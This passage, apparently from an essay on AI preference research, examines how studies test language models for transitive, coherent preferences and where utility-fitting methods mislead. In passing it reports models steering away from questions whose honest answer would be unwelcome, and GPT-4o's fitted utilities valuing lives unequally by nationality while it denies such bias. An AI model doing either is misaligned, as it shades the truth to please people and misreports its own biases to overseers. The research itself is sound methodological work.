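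| Averages the two orders | x wins 50.8 per cent of the time, so the model looks almost indifferent |
| Corrects the logits for position | x would win 73 per cent of the time, so the model looks as if it prefers x |

None of these treatments is simply a mistake, but each assumes something about what the model would do if position didn't matter. In this example, the corrected preference would rarely affect the model's output.

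### Portfolios and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investments described by two numbers, an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly for the seven models with public weights. They estimated the odds of each answer for the other five, in most cases by asking repeatedly.

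After the correction for position, the models' choices were largely transitive. The researchers took sets of three portfolios in which a model chose a over b and b over c, and checked whether it also chose a over c. Random choices would score 0.5 on this test. The models scored from 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to 1.000. They also favoured any portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative.

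The models did much worse on two other tests. When options A and B were the same portfolio, several models printed the same letter almost every time. A shopper who always takes the left of two identical tins isn't incoherent, and Buchanan and Foster point out that the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But this result undermines their suggestion that we can observe a model's utilities directly in its logits. The same portfolio can't have two utilities, so the logits must reflect something besides utility.

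The researchers also added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. This should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but it did in every model. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest average score on this test, 0.122, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Its preferences resemble those of Davidson's tenant, who let the medium house affect his choice between the large and small ones. According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the instability affects its choices only when two options are nearly equal.

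### How fitting a utility model can build in coherence

Like the formula for Boltzmann rationality, the random-utility model assigns each option a single number and ranks options by it, so it can't represent a cycle. The fitted preferences will be transitive whatever answers a researcher feeds into the model, so their transitivity is no evidence about the language model. The relevant evidence is how well the fitted preferences match the answers.

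A good fit to the answers used in the fitting proves little. Suppose a model chooses once between each pair of three drinks by the equivalent of tossing a coin. Three quarters of the time, its choices contain no cycle and some ranking fits all of them. Otherwise, the best ranking fits two out of three. On average, a ranking chosen afterwards fits

¾ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ ≈ 92 per cent

of the answers, although the model has no ranking. If the researcher asks again, the same ranking will predict only half of the new answers. Held-back choices, which Mazeika and colleagues used, guard against this error.

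Another safeguard is to replace the real answers with random ones and repeat the analysis. In the example above, random answers would also give about 92 per cent, so the researcher would see that her result was no evidence of coherence. With 500 outcomes and many comparisons, random answers would fit much less well, so a good fit to the real ones would be stronger evidence.

A ranking can predict held-back choices better than chance even when those choices form a cycle. Suppose a language model chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each 90 per cent of the time. The best ranking orders two of the three pairs correctly, so it predicts 90 per cent of the answers for those pairs and 10 per cent for the third, or about 63 per cent overall. A researcher who had nothing to compare this with might call it a sign of emerging coherence. But a model like Fishburn's, which assigns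 a number to each pair of options, would predict 90 per cent. The researcher therefore needs to compare the ranking with a model that allows cycles, and with one that predicts answers only from the order in which the options appear.

Whether a test finds incoherent preferences also depends on which pairs the tester asks about. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues saved time by starting with a random selection and then concentrating on pairs whose utilities seemed close. This refines a ranking efficiently but is a poor way to find cycles like those Tversky found. One of Tversky's students preferred each gamble to the next one in the series, but preferred the last to the first. A program that had fitted utilities to the choices between neighbouring gambles would place the first and last gambles farthest apart, so it would be unlikely to select the pair that completes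 the cycle.

In an optional last step of the method, if the fitted utilities predict an unasked comparison with enough confidence, the program adds the predicted answer to the data and fits the utilities again. Some of the evidence for transitivity then comes from assuming it. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting cycles only among answers that the language model gave, and by asking about distant pairs as often as close ones.

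Fitted utilities can also lead to surprising claims that no single answer supports. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a ratio they calculated by fitting curves to its utilities for different numbers of lives. They note that the model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. An interpreter has to explain both the denial and the curves. The model may have a bias that it doesn't report, or it may not treat a choice between two sentences about deaths, given without context, as a decision about whom to save.

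### Choices that models have to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the options more real by having models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested twenty models from ten companies, including some that were newer and more capable than those Mazeika and colleagues had used. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions and then answered its choice. In another, it chose between two professional tasks, such as one from law and one from estate agency, and began work, but the researchers stopped it after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money.

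Wang and colleagues compare this design to experiments in which people play one of their chosen gambles for money, which gives them a financial reason to answer honestly. The comparison assumes that a model cares which task it does, and whether models care is part of what we want to know. But the design at least connects the letter a model prints with what it does next.

The models' choices showed a good deal of structure. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, and they preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than they did for creative tasks of similar length. This gap was wider in more capable models, especially those that always reason before they answer.

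Wang and colleagues asked models to write about anything they liked, and another model labelled 84 per cent of the 400 essays "contemplative". They then had a model write questions that might have prompted such essays. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type of question that real people had asked, which the researchers call a preference for leisure. A bibliotechnist might reply that models choose questions whose answers they are already likely to produce. An interpretationist could accept this account of the mechanism and still call a lasting tendency to seek out one kind of work a preference.

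Cycles became rarer as capability increased, with a correlation of −0.67 in the experiment on questions. But models that strongly favoured the option in one position also had more cycles. On a scale where 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first option on professional tasks, or odds of 257 to 1. When Wang and colleagues left out every model with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation for questions weakened only to −0.60, but the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the remaining correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

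They prefer to keep the biased models in, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict whether someone could exploit a model, but less helpful for deciding whether the model has preferences. Because the order of the options was random, a model that always chose the first one would produce about as many cycles as a customer who tossed a coin. Yet it would be following a perfectly regular rule that has nothing to do with the options, like the woman who always takes the cup on the left.

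Position mattered less when models could reason before answering. On professional tasks, the average bias was 101 points (odds of less than 2 to 1) for models that reasoned and 417 points (odds of 11 to 1) for models that didn't. The two groups also differed in other ways, which may explain the gap. But the gap suggests that tests that allow only a single-letter answer, like Buchanan and Foster's, may underestimate how coherent a model can be when it has time to compare the options.

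Other studies have found larger gaps between what models say and what they do. Wang and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models state nearly the same values but often depart from them in their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. If a model ranks one outcome far above another but the prospect of getting it does not change what the model does, it is doubtful that the ranking expresses a desire.

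Companies have also begun to run such tests. Anthropic has reported the task preferences of several of its Claude models in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to Wang and colleagues, these reports cover only five features of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

### Goals against mechanical rules

An interpretationist needs to know whether attributing goals to a model explains its behaviour well. One way to measure this, which makes Dennett's intentional stance testable, is to describe the system both as pursuing a goal and as following a mechanical rule, then check which description gave the higher probability to what the system did.

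GPT-4o's six answers about cars and money make a small example. It printed A in four of them and B in two. Suppose the mechanical rule is "print A", and the model follows it 95 per cent of the time. The probability of those six answers is then

0.95⁴ × 0.05² ≈ 0.002.

Suppose instead that the model prefers $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000, prints A when the sum is $3,000, and follows this pattern 95 per cent of the time. The probability is now 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, about 360 times higher than under the first description. The researcher should therefore multiply her prior odds for the second description against the first by about 360.

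But we wrote the second description after seeing the answers, and a list of the six answers would have fit them just as well. To compare the descriptions fairly, the researcher should fix them and then test them on new sums, such as $500 and $20,000. She should also treat a description that needs more special cases as less likely from the start.

An interpretationist also has to restrict what can count as a goal. Otherwise a model that always prints A would count as pursuing a goal perfectly, just as a stone would. The goal should concern the outcomes that the letters stand for. Even then, describing a system by its goal can yield the same predictions as describing its mechanism. Saying that a thermostat aims at 70 degrees, for example, predicts the same behavior as saying that its switch closes below 70. An interpretationist might still attribute a goal to the thermostat, but the goal would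 add nothing to the mechanical account.

The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is the bibliotechnist's, that a model prints what people would usually say. Like the hypothesis that models have preferences, it predicts that a model will take $10,000 over an ordinary used car. To tell the two apart, we would need choices that are coherent but differ from what people usually say. Models' dislike of estate agency tasks may be an example, since Wang and colleagues can find no obvious reason for it in training. But they had no human participants for comparison and no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they can't tell how much of the pattern came directly from human text.

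### Interpreting an inconsistent result

Suppose a model, in separate conversations, chooses explaining a concept over fixing a computer, fixing a computer over writing a poem, and writing a poem over explaining a concept. A researcher can explain these choices in at least four ways, each of which leads to further predictions.

| Explanation | What else she should find |
|---|---|
| The model has no preferences among these tasks | Position and wording predict its choices better than the tasks do |
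| It has preferences, and they are locally incoherent | The cycle survives changes of order and wording, and the tasks still predict most of its other choices |
| She has combined the choices of several agents | The cycle disappears when she separates the answers by character or conversation |
| It understood the tasks differently in different prompts | The cycle disappears when each prompt describes the tasks in full |

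She should start by swapping the order, which takes little effort and would probably eliminate many apparent cycles. If the cycle remains, she can repeat each question to see whether a mixture of coherent characters could explain it. She can test this with the triangle inequality, which Regenwetter and colleagues used for people whose rankings change. If the model makes each of the three choices 90 per cent of the time, in both orders, its answers violate the inequality by a wide margin. No mixture of coherent characters could produce these answers unless the mixture changed from one question to the next.

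That condition could fail if different tasks made the network answer as different characters. A prompt that mentions a poem might make it answer as a poet, who prefers poems to explanations, while a prompt about computers might make it answer as a technician. The researcher could name the character at the start of every conversation, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the politicians, and see whether the cycle remains. She could also look for signs of a change of character in the network's internal activity. Chalmers's kind of evidence would be most useful for this second test.

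A researcher can check whether the model understood the tasks in the same way each time by asking it what each one involves, or by describing them in more detail. Such doubts are stronger for "You receive a kayak" than for a question that the model goes on to answer, because it is unclear what receiving a kayak would be for a language model.

A cycle that survived all these checks would be good evidence of a locally incoherent preference if the model's other choices among tasks made sense. The researcher could not explain the cycle as a change of taste, as Davidson could with his participants, because the weights are the same throughout. But if almost nothing about the tasks predicted what the model chose, and its choices did not affect how it worked, she would have no reason to call them preferences. An interpretationist would conclude that the model has no preferences among these tasks,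 while Chalmers might want to look inside the network first.
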